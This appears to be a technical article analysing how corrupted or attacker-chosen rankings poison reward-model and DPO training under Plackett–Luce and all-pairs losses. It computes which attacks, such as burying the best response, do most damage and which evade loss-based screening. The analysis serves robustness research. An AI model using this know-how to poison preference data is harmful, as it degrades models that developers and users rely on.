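Search engine training has a similar problem when queries return different numbers of documents. In *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2006) warned that pairwise training can bias a model toward queries with many relevant documents, and they modified the loss to prevent this. *Neural ranking models for document retrieval* (2021) points out that one wrong relevance score can mislabel several pairs. Neither paper covers attacks, but a wrong score that moves one document has the same effect on the pairs as an attacker who moves one response. A correction for the number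 of documents per query would therefore also limit the damage from such an error.

The rise in the loss is less reliable than the gradient shift for comparing rankings of different lengths, because it depends on how far apart the scores are and the gradient shift doesn't. If nine responses have scores one point apart, a full reversal raises the averaged loss by 3.33, compared with 1.67 for the four responses in the example. But the nine scores span eight points, and the four span only three. If the nine scores were evenly spaced over three points, the rise would be only 1.25.

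### From a shifted gradient to a wrong score

A gradient shift changes the direction of training. How wrong the trained model will be depends on both that shift and how strongly the rest of the data counteracts it.

Yang and colleagues bound the error for log-linear DPO with a penalty on large changes in the weights. This loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction at no less than some fixed rate, m. If the gradient at a given point has length ε, the trained weights lie within ε/m of that point. So if a corruption shifts the gradient by length S at the weights that honest data would produce, it can move the trained weights by at most S/m. The same shift can move them farther where the loss is flatter.

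One corrupted ranking changes the fitted scores less when there is more honest data. Suppose many labellers rank A, B, C and D, and the items' average numbers of wins match those predicted by scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose also that the model can set each score freely. An attacker then changes one ranking from A, B, C, D to D, A, B, C. The gap between A and D shrinks from 3 to about 2.9 if there are 100 rankings, and to about 2.99 if there are 1,000. The pooled gradient shifts by the same amount in both cases.

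At the other extreme, a prompt may have only one ranking. If the model could set each score freely, it would learn that ranking's order even if the order was corrupted. The scores would also never converge, because training could always lower the loss by spreading them further apart. Hamilton and colleagues explain that estimates are finite only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A single ranking can't meet this condition because its top response never loses.

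In practice, even when a prompt has only one ranking, the reward model's scores for its responses also depend on rankings from other prompts, because the parameters are shared. If many honest rankings favour responses like A over responses like D, they can outweigh the false one. How well they do so depends on the features the model has learned, which can't be inferred from the constant shift in the score gradient. The limit S/m also has no general equivalent for neural networks, because their losses aren't strongly convex.

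Yang and colleagues tested how flipped labels change a trained model, using a log-linear model and 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Flipping seven labels moved the trained model's response probabilities by about 0.224 from those of a model trained on clean data, measured as a sum of absolute differences. In related tests, their method sometimes chose different pairs from the ones in the intended attack, yet the trained model ended up almost as close to the intended result. They attribute this to the small number of comparisons. Quite different sets of flips can therefore produce similar models, so a developer can't infer the damage from a list of the flipped pairs alone.

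Influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one training example had a different weight, offer a more direct way to estimate the damage. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies them to reward models, estimating how each preference label affects the loss on a small validation set. The estimate depends on the validation set, so a flipped pair might look harmless on one and damaging on another. A validation set that favours concise responses, for example, can reveal labels that teach the model to prefer length.

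Even a measurable error in the reward model may not carry over to the language model trained with it. Yang and colleagues note that the outcome also depends on the reinforcement learning method and on the penalty for moving away from the original language model. Their constant-shift result for reward models does not cover this second stage of training.

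## What the same corruption does to the Plackett–Luce loss

The Plackett–Luce loss treats a ranking as a series of choices rather than a set of pairs, so the number of flipped pairs is a poor guide to how much a corrupted ranking affects the loss. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes extending probabilistic ranking models, such as Plackett–Luce, as a common way to train on more than two responses. The figures below are calculated from the definition of the loss unless a source is cited.

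### The gradient on one response's score

At each stage, the loss adds the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the remaining scores and subtracts the score of the chosen response. The first part has a simple derivative. For any remaining response, it is the probability the model gives to choosing that response at that stage. The second part contributes −1, and does so only once, when the labeller chooses the response. For the response in place m, the gradient is therefore:

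gradient = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability of choosing that response from those left at stage i. Han and Xu derive the same expression. They note that if labellers follow the model and the scores are correct, the probabilities sum to 1 on average, so the average gradient is zero.

A labeller chooses each response only once but can pass it over up to k−1 times, so the gradient on its score lies between −1 and k−1. In a ranking of nine responses, one labeller can push a score up with a strength of at most 1 but down with a strength of up to 8. With the pooled all-pairs loss, the gradient can reach k−1 in either direction.

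An untrained model that gives four responses equal scores has selection probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 at the three stages. The gradients are:

| Place in the ranking | Plackett–Luce | All-pairs, pooled | All-pairs, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

When the reward model scores four responses equally, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes the last-place score down about 1.4 times as strongly as it pushes the first-place score up. With nine equally scored responses, the gradient is −0.89 for first place and 1.83 for last place, so the ratio rises to about 2.

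### Burying the best response and promoting the worst

Two attacks that each move a single response illustrate this asymmetry. One moves the best response to last place, and the other moves the worst response to first place. Both flip k−1 pairs, and under the pooled all-pairs loss both shift the gradient by the same total amount, which is 6 for four responses.

On an untrained model, Plackett–Luce treats the two attacks alike as well. Adding up the absolute shifts on all four scores gives 3.67 for each. The difference appears once the model has learned something. With A, B, C and D scored 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, the Plackett–Luce gradients are:

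| Submitted ranking | A | B | C | D | Total shift from the honest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (honest) | −0.36 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0 |
| D, A, B, C (worst promoted) | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.45 | −0.97 | 2.72 |
| B, C, D, A (best buried) | 2.44 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.88 | 5.59 |
| D, B, C, A (best and worst exchanged) | 2.19 | −0.52 | −0.70 | −0.97 | 5.09 |
| D, C, B, A (full reversal) | 2.04 | −0.25 | −0.82 | −0.97 | 4.79 |

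Burying A now shifts the gradient about twice as much as promoting D. As the scores move further apart, the total shift from promotion approaches 2 at any ranking length, which is the shift that flipping a single pair produces. The total shift from burying approaches 2(k−1) for k responses, or 16 for nine.

Exchanging A and D changes the gradients on B and C under Plackett–Luce, but not under the all-pairs loss. In the corrupted ranking, B and C are each chosen while the stronger response A is still available, so training on it raises both of their scores.

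The shift depends on the current scores, so even with a linear reward model, an attacker can't calculate the effect of a false ranking once before training and rely on it throughout, as is possible with pairs. Han and Xu explain that the Bradley–Terry gradient splits into a part that depends only on the scores and a part that depends only on the result, but in a Plackett–Luce ranking of three or more items, the selection probabilities also depend on which items have already been picked.

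The gradient from one ranking is still limited. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* shows that in a log-linear model each choice adds a gradient no longer than twice the longest feature vector. The final choice has only one option and adds nothing, so if feature vectors have length at most 1, a ranking of nine produces a gradient no longer than 16. The corresponding limit for the pooled all-pairs loss is 40. Longer rankings therefore carry extra weight under Plackett–Luce too, unless the developer divides by the number of choices, but the weight grows roughly with k rather than k².

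### The two losses side by side

The next table shows how much each false ranking raises the loss above its value for the honest ranking, which is 1.161 for Plackett–Luce and 1.242 for the pooled all-pairs loss. Because the two losses have different scales, the table also gives each rise as a share of the rise that a full reversal causes under the same loss. This share is the same whether the all-pairs loss is pooled or averaged.

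| Submitted ranking | Flipped pairs | Plackett–Luce rise | Share of reversal | All-pairs rise, pooled | All-pairs rise, averaged | Share of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D (top neighbours swapped) | 1 | 0.76 | 13% | 1 | 0.17 | 10% |
| A, C, B, D (middle neighbours swapped) | 1 | 0.81 | 14% | 1 | 0.17 | 10% |
| A, B, D, C (bottom neighbours swapped) | 1 | 1.00 | 17% | 1 | 0.17 | 10% |
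| D, A, B, C (worst promoted) | 3 | 3.00 | 50% | 6 | 1.00 | 60% |
| B, D, A, C | 3 | 3.58 | 60% | 5 | 0.83 | 50% |
| B, C, D, A (best buried) | 3 | 5.50 | 92% | 6 | 1.00 | 60% |
| D, B, C, A (best and worst exchanged) | 5 | 5.81 | 97% | 9 | 1.50 | 90% |
| D, C, B, A (full reversal) | 6 | 6.00 | 100% | 10 | 1.67 | 100% |

Burying A flips only half of the pairs, but it has 92 per cent of the effect of reversing the whole ranking under Plackett–Luce, compared with 60 per cent under the all-pairs loss.

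Burying A produces a larger loss than promoting D because it corrupts three choices instead of one. When the attacker promotes D to first place, the first choice is very unlikely under the model and has a loss of 3.44. D is then removed, and the remaining choices rank A, B and C correctly, adding only 0.72. When the attacker moves A to last place, the strongest response stays available while the labeller appears to choose B, then C, then D over it. Those three choices have losses of 1.44, 2.17 and 3.05, which rise as A loses to weaker responses.

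The gap between the losses widens in longer rankings. If nine responses have scores one point apart, moving the best to last place flips 8 of the 36 pairs. Under Plackett–Luce, this produces 93 per cent of the increase in loss that reversing the whole ranking would, compared with 30 per cent under the all-pairs loss. Moving the worst to first place also produces 30 per cent under the all-pairs loss, but only 22 per cent under Plackett–Luce.

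These percentages depend on the scores. Under Plackett–Luce, ranking the best of four responses last has 84 per cent of the effect of a full reversal when the responses are half a point apart, and 98 per cent when they are two points apart. The all-pairs figure stays at 60 per cent for any even spacing. Under Plackett–Luce, then, the more confidently a model separates good responses from bad ones, the closer this attack comes to the effect of a full reversal.

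The choice of loss also changes which false ranking stands out least. Of the three orders that put D above A with only three flips, B, D, A, C raises the all-pairs loss least, but D, A, B, C raises the Plackett–Luce loss least. A developer who screens for high-loss rankings will catch different attacks depending on which loss they use.

Unlike either of these losses, a loss based on the Mallows model simply counts flipped pairs. In that model, a ranking's probability falls by a constant factor for each pair on which it disagrees with a central ranking. If the central ranking is the honest one, burying A has exactly half the effect of a reversal. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* cites recent work that extends preference training to Mallows-type models.

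### The ranking with the highest loss

Checking all 24 orders of four responses is easy and shows that the full reversal has the highest Plackett–Luce loss, but nine responses have 362,880 orders. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* proves that the ranking with the highest loss always lists the responses from lowest to highest current score, so no search is necessary.

The proof exchanges neighbours. Suppose that a ranking puts a response with score a directly before one with a lower score b, and let R be the summed exponentials of all the scores that come after both. Swapping the two has no effect on earlier stages, where both responses are still available, or on later stages, where both have gone. The sum at the first of their two stages also stays the same, because it includes both of them. Only the sum at the second stage changes, and the loss rises by:

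log(exp(a) + R) − log(exp(b) + R)

This is positive because a is greater than b. The subtracted scores add up to the same total in any order, so they don't affect the comparison. Whenever a higher-scored response comes directly before a lower-scored one, swapping them raises the loss. From any starting order, repeated swaps end with the scores in ascending order. Responses with equal scores can be in either order.

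The formula also explains the neighbour swaps in the table. At the bottom of the ranking, R is zero and the rise is the full score difference, a − b. Higher up, R is larger and dilutes the difference. Starting from the honest ranking, six swaps lead to the full reversal:

| Swap | Resulting ranking | Plackett–Luce rise so far | Pooled all-pairs rise so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, A, C, D | 0.76 | 1 |
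| A and C | B, C, A, D | 2.50 | 3 |
| A and D | B, C, D, A | 5.50 | 6 |
| C and D | B, D, C, A | 5.58 | 7 |
| B and D | D, B, C, A | 5.81 | 9 |
| B and C | D, C, B, A | 6.00 | 10 |

The first three swaps move A to the bottom. A's large exponential is then part of R in every remaining swap, so the last three swaps together add only 0.50 to the Plackett–Luce loss, compared with 4 to the pooled all-pairs loss.

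The theorem lets a developer train against the worst possible order without listing every order, and the paper uses it to build a robust loss. But the ranking with the highest loss does not always do the most damage. In the gradient table, the full reversal pushes A's score down with a strength of 2.04, while burying A alone pushes it down with a strength of 2.44. The reversal is weaker because B remains available until just before A's turn, and the model assigns a higher probability to a labeller passing over A when a strong rival is present. An attacker whose only aim is to discredit A therefore does more damage by leaving the other responses in their honest order.

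As with the all-pairs loss, the order with the highest loss depends on the model's current scores, which may be wrong early in training.

### Why efficiency does not imply robustness

Zhu and colleagues proved that, for large samples, Plackett–Luce is more statistically efficient than the all-pairs loss on honest rankings. This doesn't show that it copes better with dishonest ones, because efficiency measures how much the estimates vary when the model of the labellers is correct. Robustness, which is how far the estimates move when some of the data violates that model, is a separate property.

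In other statistical models, making an estimator more robust often makes it less efficient. *Robust and Adaptive Functional Logistic Regression* (2023) studies a family of estimators with a setting that controls this trade-off, where a higher value gives more resistance to outliers but less efficiency. *Robust and efficient estimation of nonparametric generalized linear models* (2022) uses the same approach, and at a setting of zero its estimator becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. Minimising the Plackett–Luce loss is also a form of maximum likelihood.

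The second paper uses the influence function to measure robustness. It counts an estimator as robust if a small proportion of contamination can have only a limited effect on the estimate, and finds that maximum likelihood is not robust in its setting. This test does not distinguish the two ranking losses, because the influence of a false ranking is bounded under both if the honest data determines the scores well enough. A ranking of fixed length has finitely many possible orders, and with bounded features each order produces a bounded gradient. The losses should therefore be compared by how large the influence is.

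The example with four responses allows a direct calculation. Suppose that honest labellers follow the Plackett–Luce model with true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, that there are very many rankings, and that the reward model can set each score freely. An attacker then replaces 1 per cent of the rankings, chosen at random, with copies of one false order. The influence function gives a first-order estimate of how much the gap of 3 between A and D shrinks:

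| False ranking | Shrinkage under Plackett–Luce | Shrinkage under all-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| D, A, B, C (worst promoted) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| B, C, D, A (best buried) | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| D, B, C, A (best and worst exchanged) | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| D, C, B, A (full reversal) | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Both columns measure changes in the fitted scores, so these figures are on a common scale, unlike the rises in the loss. Pooling and averaging give the same result here because every ranking has four responses.

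In this example, Plackett–Luce is more efficient than the all-pairs method. The variance of its estimate of the A–D gap is about 9 per cent lower, so the all-pairs method needs about 10 per cent more honest rankings for the same precision. Three of the four attacks also affect Plackett–Luce less, but burying the best response does about a third more damage to it than to the all-pairs method. An attacker who knows which loss the developer uses can choose the attack to suit it, so Plackett–Luce's efficiency does not guarantee that an attack will do less damage.

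Both properties come from how strongly the method responds to unlikely rankings. Under the true scores, an honest labeller would submit D, A, B, C in about 1.6 per cent of cases, but B, C, D, A in only 0.13 per cent. If all labellers were honest, the second ranking would be much stronger evidence that the scores were wrong, so an efficient method should respond to it strongly. The method responds just as strongly when an attacker submits it.

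An inefficient method is not necessarily safer either. A developer could keep only each labeller's first choice and discard the rest of the ranking. Han and Xu find that, for estimators of this kind, using fewer choices increases the standard deviation of the estimates. In the example, the variance of the estimated A–D gap becomes 4.7 times as large. The buried ranking then counts only as a vote for B and leaves the gap between A and D unchanged. But honest labellers put D first only 3.2 per cent of the time, so the votes from the promotion attack make a large difference. Replacing 1 per cent of the rankings shrinks the gap by about 0.27, more than five times the effect on the full Plackett–Luce method.

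### Contamination in experiments

Han, Pan and Tsang (2018), in *Robust Plackett-Luce Model for k-ary Crowdsourced Preferences*, compared the two plain methods on noisy three-item rankings. Their simulation had 1,000 items and 600 workers who each submitted 1,000 rankings, and worker reliability varied across four settings. They updated both models one ranking at a time and measured how many pairs of items each model ordered correctly.

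The Plackett–Luce versions did slightly better than the all-pairs versions overall, but with malicious workers the accuracy curves of the two plain methods overlapped. The simulation's parameters imply that these workers ranked all three items correctly about 15 per cent of the time and flipped about half of the pairs on average, much as random guessing would. Because they followed no targeted strategy, the result is little evidence of how the methods would perform against an attacker who always ranks the best item last.

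Han and colleagues also tested the methods on students' rankings of one another's work, using the teaching assistants' grades as the correct answer. After one pass through the data, the results were:

| Dataset | Students | Pieces of work | Plackett–Luce accuracy | All-pairs accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posters | 148 | 42 | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| Final reports | 153 | 44 | 73.8% | 72.2% |

With ten passes, the poster results were almost unchanged, but on the final reports Plackett–Luce rose to 75.6 per cent while all-pairs stayed at 72.3 per cent. So the better method depended on the dataset, even though both datasets came from the same class. The students were mostly careful graders, so the comparison covers ordinary disagreement, not attacks.

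*Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tries to make Plackett–Luce itself more robust. Standard Bayesian estimation becomes more certain as data accumulates, even if the rankings don't fit the model. To limit this, the paper's method raises the probability of each ranking to the power α/(α + N), where N is the number of rankings and α reflects how far the user trusts the data. With α at 100 and 900 rankings, the power is 0.1, so the data counts for as much as 90 rankings would in the standard method. The data never counts for more than α rankings, however many arrive. The method consistently outperformed the alternatives on four real datasets.

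This correction limits overconfidence, but it is a weak defence against a deliberate attack. It applies the same power to every ranking, so a false ranking keeps its share of the weight. If the user has no prior beliefs about the scores, the correction does not change the best-fitting scores.

Since burying works by making a response lose one choice after another, a developer might look for it by fitting the model once to the top choices alone and once to the whole rankings, then comparing the results. But the two fits can also differ on honest data. In a working paper on the rank-ordered logit model (economists' name for Plackett–Luce with features), Yan and Yoo report that the estimates often vary significantly with the number of places used. The usual explanation is that people rank their less preferred options incoherently, but Yan and Yoo show with simulations that the same pattern can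 arise when the model misdescribes the random part of people's preferences. A difference between the two fits could therefore come from an attacker, from careless ranking of the lower places, or from a model that doesn't suit the labellers.

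## Corrupted four-way rankings in an UltraFeedback experiment

In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (July 2026), Xudong Wu, Jian Qian and colleagues measured how much worse language models become when trained on corrupted rankings, which the change in a loss doesn't show. They corrupted rankings of four responses, trained models on them and compared the models' own rankings with clean ones.

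### The set-up and the measure

The rankings came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has four responses with AI-generated quality scores. The researchers mainly trained two language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, which have 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. They corrupted the training rankings but not the test rankings.

The experiment used DPO, which does not train a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is β times the logarithm of the trained model's probability of giving that response divided by the original model's probability of giving it. These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce formulas as a reward model's scores, so the results are relevant to reward models, but only indirectly.

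The researchers measured agreement with the clean rankings by Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and random orders average 0. For four responses without ties, tau is 1 − d/3, where d is the Kendall distance. A model with an average tau of 0.362 therefore agrees with the clean ranking on about 68 per cent of pairs and gets about 1.9 of the six wrong.

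### Two ways to corrupt a ranking

Near-tie corruption swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest quality scores, imitating an honest labeller who struggles to tell them apart. The swap flips one of the six pairs.

Top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place. This flips one pair if the response was second, two if it was third and three if it was last. The paper and its appendix don't state how the promoted response was chosen. If each of the three was equally likely, the corruption flips an average of two of the six pairs.

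The researchers corrupted either 40 per cent or all of the training rankings. The shares of flipped pairs below are derived, and those for top-rank corruption assume that every possible draw is equally likely. The other columns give the measured tau for ordinary pairwise DPO and ordinary Plackett–Luce training.

| Training rankings | Flipped pairs | 0.6B, pairwise | 0.6B, Plackett–Luce | 8B, pairwise | 8B, Plackett–Luce |
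|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| 40% near-tie | 7% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.291 | 0.348 |
| 100% near-tie | 17% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| 40% top-rank | 13% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.302 | 0.321 |
| 100% top-rank | 33% | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

Near-tie corruption did little harm, even when applied to every ranking. When top-rank corruption was applied to every ranking, the 8B model did little better than guessing, which would match the clean rankings on 50 per cent of pairs. The model agreed with them on about 52 per cent of pairs after pairwise training and 55 per cent after Plackett–Luce training.

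For the 8B model, Plackett–Luce scored higher than pairwise training in every row, but it already led by 0.046 on clean data. Corrupting the top of every ranking lowered its score by 0.259, only slightly less than the 0.277 drop for pairwise training. For the 0.6B model, pairwise training was slightly better on clean data and when every ranking had a near-tie swap. Plackett–Luce was clearly better only when every ranking had a false first place.

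The damage grew faster than the number of flipped pairs. Raising top-rank corruption from 40 to 100 per cent multiplies the flipped pairs by 2.5, but it multiplied the 8B model's loss of tau under Plackett–Luce by more than six. Most rankings still put the originally best response first at 40 per cent corruption, but none do at 100 per cent.

The researchers also tested two older models. When the top of every ranking was corrupted, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a tau of −0.016 after pairwise training and 0.051 after Plackett–Luce training. It picked the best of four responses about 26 per cent of the time with either method, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For Qwen2.5-7B, corrupting the top of 40 per cent of the rankings lowered tau from 0.333 to 0.138 with pairwise training, but only from 0.390 to 0.341 with Plackett–Luce. The same corruption lowered tau by only 0.014 for Qwen3-8B with pairwise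 training, so its effect varied greatly between models of similar size.

### How much of the difference is noise

Small differences in these results are unreliable. The paper gives both 0.284 and 0.261 for what appears to be the same setting, the 0.6B model trained on clean rankings with the robust loss at a weight of 10 per cent. With pairwise training, Qwen2.5-7B did better when 40 per cent of the rankings had near-tie corruption (0.365) than when the data were clean.

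The number of test prompts may explain part of this. In the appendix's tests of the 0.6B model, every rate of picking the best response is a multiple of 1/300 to within rounding, which suggests 300 test prompts. The tau of one random ranking of four has a standard deviation of 0.49, so an average over 300 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing two methods on the same prompts reduces the error somewhat, but many of the gaps in the table are no larger than 0.03.

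Plackett–Luce's advantage under full top-rank corruption is more credible because it appeared in all three models tested this way, with gaps of 0.083, 0.064 and 0.067.

### Do early choices dominate?

The arithmetic gives little support to the researchers' explanation of why top-rank corruption is so severe. They attribute it to the Plackett–Luce loss, in which errors at the top corrupt "the early stagewise choices that dominate the likelihood".

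The first choice contributes the largest term to the loss. In the example with A, B, C and D scored 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first choice accounts for 38 per cent of the uncorrupted ranking's loss, the second for 35 per cent and the third for 27 per cent. For an untrained model that scores all four responses equally, the shares are 44, 35 and 22 per cent.

But a large term in the honest loss doesn't make an error there more harmful. In the example, swapping two neighbours raises the loss by 0.76 at the top of the ranking and by 1.00 at the bottom. The pattern is stronger in the gradients of an untrained model, where a swap at the top shifts the gradient on each of the two responses by 0.33 and a swap at the bottom shifts it by 1.

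The number of flipped pairs explains more. The next table averages over the three possible promotions and the three possible neighbour swaps in the example:

| Corruption | Average flipped pairs | Average Plackett–Luce rise | Average pooled all-pairs rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours swapped | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Lower response promoted to top | 2 | 1.84 | 3.33 |
| Ratio | 2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Under Plackett–Luce, a promotion raises the loss about twice as much as a neighbour swap, roughly in line with the number of pairs it flips. The ratio is higher under the all-pairs loss, which has no early choices.

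The quality gap between the responses also matters. The example spaces its scores evenly, but near-tie corruption always picks the closest neighbours, so the example probably understates the difference between the two corruptions.

The results for both Qwen3 models also fit this account. Near-tie corruption of every ranking and top-rank corruption of 40 per cent of rankings flip similar numbers of pairs, and under Plackett–Luce they reduced performance by almost the same amount: 0.044 and 0.045 for the smaller model, and 0.040 and 0.041 for the larger. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, top-rank corruption reduced performance by 0.037 and near-tie corruption by only 0.015.

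### The robust loss

The paper's main proposal is a version of the Plackett–Luce loss that allows for some false rankings:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on the reported ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking

The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. The formula assumes an adversary who can move up to a share ρ of the probability from the reported ranking to other orders. The adversary does the most harm by moving that full share to the order with the highest loss, which the developer can find by sorting the current scores from lowest to highest.

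In the example, the reported order A, B, C, D has an ordinary loss of 1.16, and the worst order has a loss of 7.16. With ρ at 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 1.16 + 0.05 × 7.16 = 1.46. For the false order D, A, B, C, the ordinary loss is 4.16 and the robust loss is 4.31. If an attacker submits the full reversal, the loss stays at 7.16 because the reported order is already the worst one.

The second part depends only on the model's scores, so it is the same whether a ranking is honest or false. At any given scores, replacing an honest ranking with a false one still shifts the gradient by 95 per cent as much as it would under the ordinary loss. The second part mainly keeps the scores from spreading too far apart. With two responses and one reported preference, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but the robust loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.94 for a weight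 of 0.05 and 2.20 for 0.10. This limits how confidently the model can learn any single ranking, true or false.

The table shows how the robust loss changed tau compared with ordinary Plackett–Luce:

| Training rankings | 0.6B, ρ = 0.05 | 0.6B, ρ = 0.10 | 8B, ρ = 0.05 | 8B, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.012 | −0.004 | −0.015 | −0.022 |
| 40% near-tie | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.008 | −0.015 |
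| 100% near-tie | +0.018 | +0.002 | +0.005 | −0.003 |
| 40% top-rank | +0.008 | −0.007 | +0.008 | −0.028 |
| 100% top-rank | +0.035 | −0.003 | +0.043 | −0.027 |

At a weight of 0.05, the loss slightly lowered accuracy on clean data and raised it somewhat on corrupted data. Only the gains under full top-rank corruption are larger than the likely noise, and Qwen2.5-0.5B had a similar gain of 0.031. Even so, the 8B model reached only 0.146, far below the 0.362 from ordinary training on clean rankings. At a weight of 0.10, the loss did worse than ordinary Plackett–Luce in every row.

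Larger weights were harmful. On the 0.6B model with 40 per cent near-tie corruption, tau fell to 0.226 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.103 at 0.5. At a weight of 1, where the reported rankings have no influence, tau was −0.053. A developer therefore has to choose the weight carefully without knowing how many rankings are false.

With clean data, the robust loss also did little harm to scores on RewardBench, a public test of whether a model prefers the better of two responses. The smaller model scored 62.6 with the robust loss at a weight of 0.05 and 61.2 with ordinary Plackett–Luce. The larger model scored about 62 with either loss.

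The researchers compared their loss with TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO, two robust versions of pairwise DPO that give more weight to pairs with a high loss. Both helped the 8B model under near-tie corruption, but when every ranking had a false first place, they scored −0.056 and −0.016, below the 0.039 of ordinary pairwise training. The researchers point out that such reweighting can amplify systematically corrupted pairs. Once the model has learned the right order, a false pair usually has a high loss, so these methods give it more weight.

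In a separate test, the language model generated new responses during training and an existing reward model ranked them. These rankings contained the reward model's own mistakes but no deliberate corruption. The same reward model then compared the trained 8B model with its starting version. The trained model won on 65.6 per cent of prompts after ordinary training on rankings of four, 67.2 per cent after training on pairs, and 71.9 per cent after training on rankings of four with the robust loss.

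### Why this is not a test of the all-pairs loss

The pairwise baseline trained on what the paper calls chosen–rejected comparisons. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs per prompt, but standard DPO uses one. Plackett–Luce used the whole ranking, so the experiment changed both the loss and the amount of ranking information used in training.

This matters most under top-rank corruption. If the promoted response becomes the chosen one and every ranking is corrupted, the truly best response is never chosen. When the promoted response is equally likely to be any of the three lower-ranked ones, two thirds of the chosen–rejected pairs are false if the rejected response is picked at random from the other three, and one third are false if it is always the last-ranked response.

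The full ranking preserves more of the honest order, because the other three responses stay correctly ordered behind the false winner. Across the three possible promotions, each of the six pairs is ordered correctly twice and incorrectly once, so the average numbers of wins are 2 for A, 1.67 for B, 1.33 for C and 1 for D. With many such rankings of the same responses, the all-pairs loss would still recover the honest order, though with the scores closer together. Plackett–Luce would also recover it. The advantage of Plackett–Luce in the experiment may therefore come from using the whole ranking, which an all-pairs baseline would also use.

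The experiment also doesn't test moving the best response to last place, which is the most dangerous attack for Plackett–Luce according to the arithmetic. Both of its corruptions are synthetic, and no attacker chose which prompts or responses to target. An attacker who always promoted responses with a particular trait would give the model a consistent pattern to learn, whereas these corruptions favour different kinds of response from one prompt to the next.

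### The nearest other comparisons

No published experiment appears to have compared the all-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses by training language-model reward models on the same deliberately corrupted rankings. The crowdsourcing simulation by Han and colleagues compared the plain versions of both methods, but its malicious workers behaved much like random guessers.

Katkuri and colleagues made the right comparison, between the all-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses, in an experiment with a simulated robot arm, but they did not corrupt the rankings. The all-pairs loss had the higher average success rate in six of the nine combinations of task and ranking length. The largest gap was for rankings of five images in a button-pressing task, where Plackett–Luce had a success rate of 26 per cent and the all-pairs loss 7 per cent. With only five runs per setting, none of the differences was statistically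 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Pairwise training also did well in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which built ranked lists of short clips of simulated behaviour. The pairwise loss was more stable than a Plackett–Luce loss applied to ten clips at a time and performed better on most tasks. This experiment did not compare the losses under deliberate corruption either.

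In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) deliberately flipped labels in a synthetic task with four candidates per prompt, then measured the probability that the trained model gave to the truly best candidate, which would be 0.25 by chance. With 5, 10 and 20 per cent of labels flipped, the better of two pairwise methods scored 0.775, 0.744 and 0.714, and the better of two listwise methods scored 0.780, 0.800 and 0.743. However, the listwise loss fits a single probability distribution over the four candidates instead of a sequence of choices, and the pairwise methods used only a sample of the pairs.

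A theorem in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that Plackett–Luce with more than two items is more robust than Bradley–Terry, but in a different sense of robustness. There, the term refers to how much one modelled preference probability changes when another changes slightly, and this change can be sharp when preferences are nearly certain. The theorem doesn't cover how far the fitted scores move when some of the training rankings are false.

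## Datasets that keep only some of the pairs

The flip counts so far assume that developers train on every pair a ranking implies. Some developers keep fewer, and their choice of pairs affects how many corrupted training pairs a corrupted ranking produces. Figures below without a named source follow from the definitions.

### UltraFeedback: one pair from four responses

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each one. GPT-4 scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four responses form six pairs, so the dataset could give 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, about 11 per cent fewer, perhaps because some responses had tied scores.

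Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, kept only one pair per prompt from this dataset to train a chat model with DPO. They used the response with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They preferred a random response to the lowest-scored one because it made the data more diverse and the training task harder. Researchers still use the reduced dataset, which has 61,100 training examples and 2,000 test examples according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

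If an attacker corrupts a ranking before this reduction, only the response in first place matters. If the honest order is A, B, C, D, putting B first makes the pair false one time in three, when A is randomly chosen as the other response. Putting C first makes it false two times in three, and putting D first always makes it false. Five of the 23 false orders leave A in first place, so they add no false pairs. One corrupted ranking can add at most one false pair instead of six, but that pair is the only one the prompt contributes to training.

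### Nectar: seven responses and no breaking

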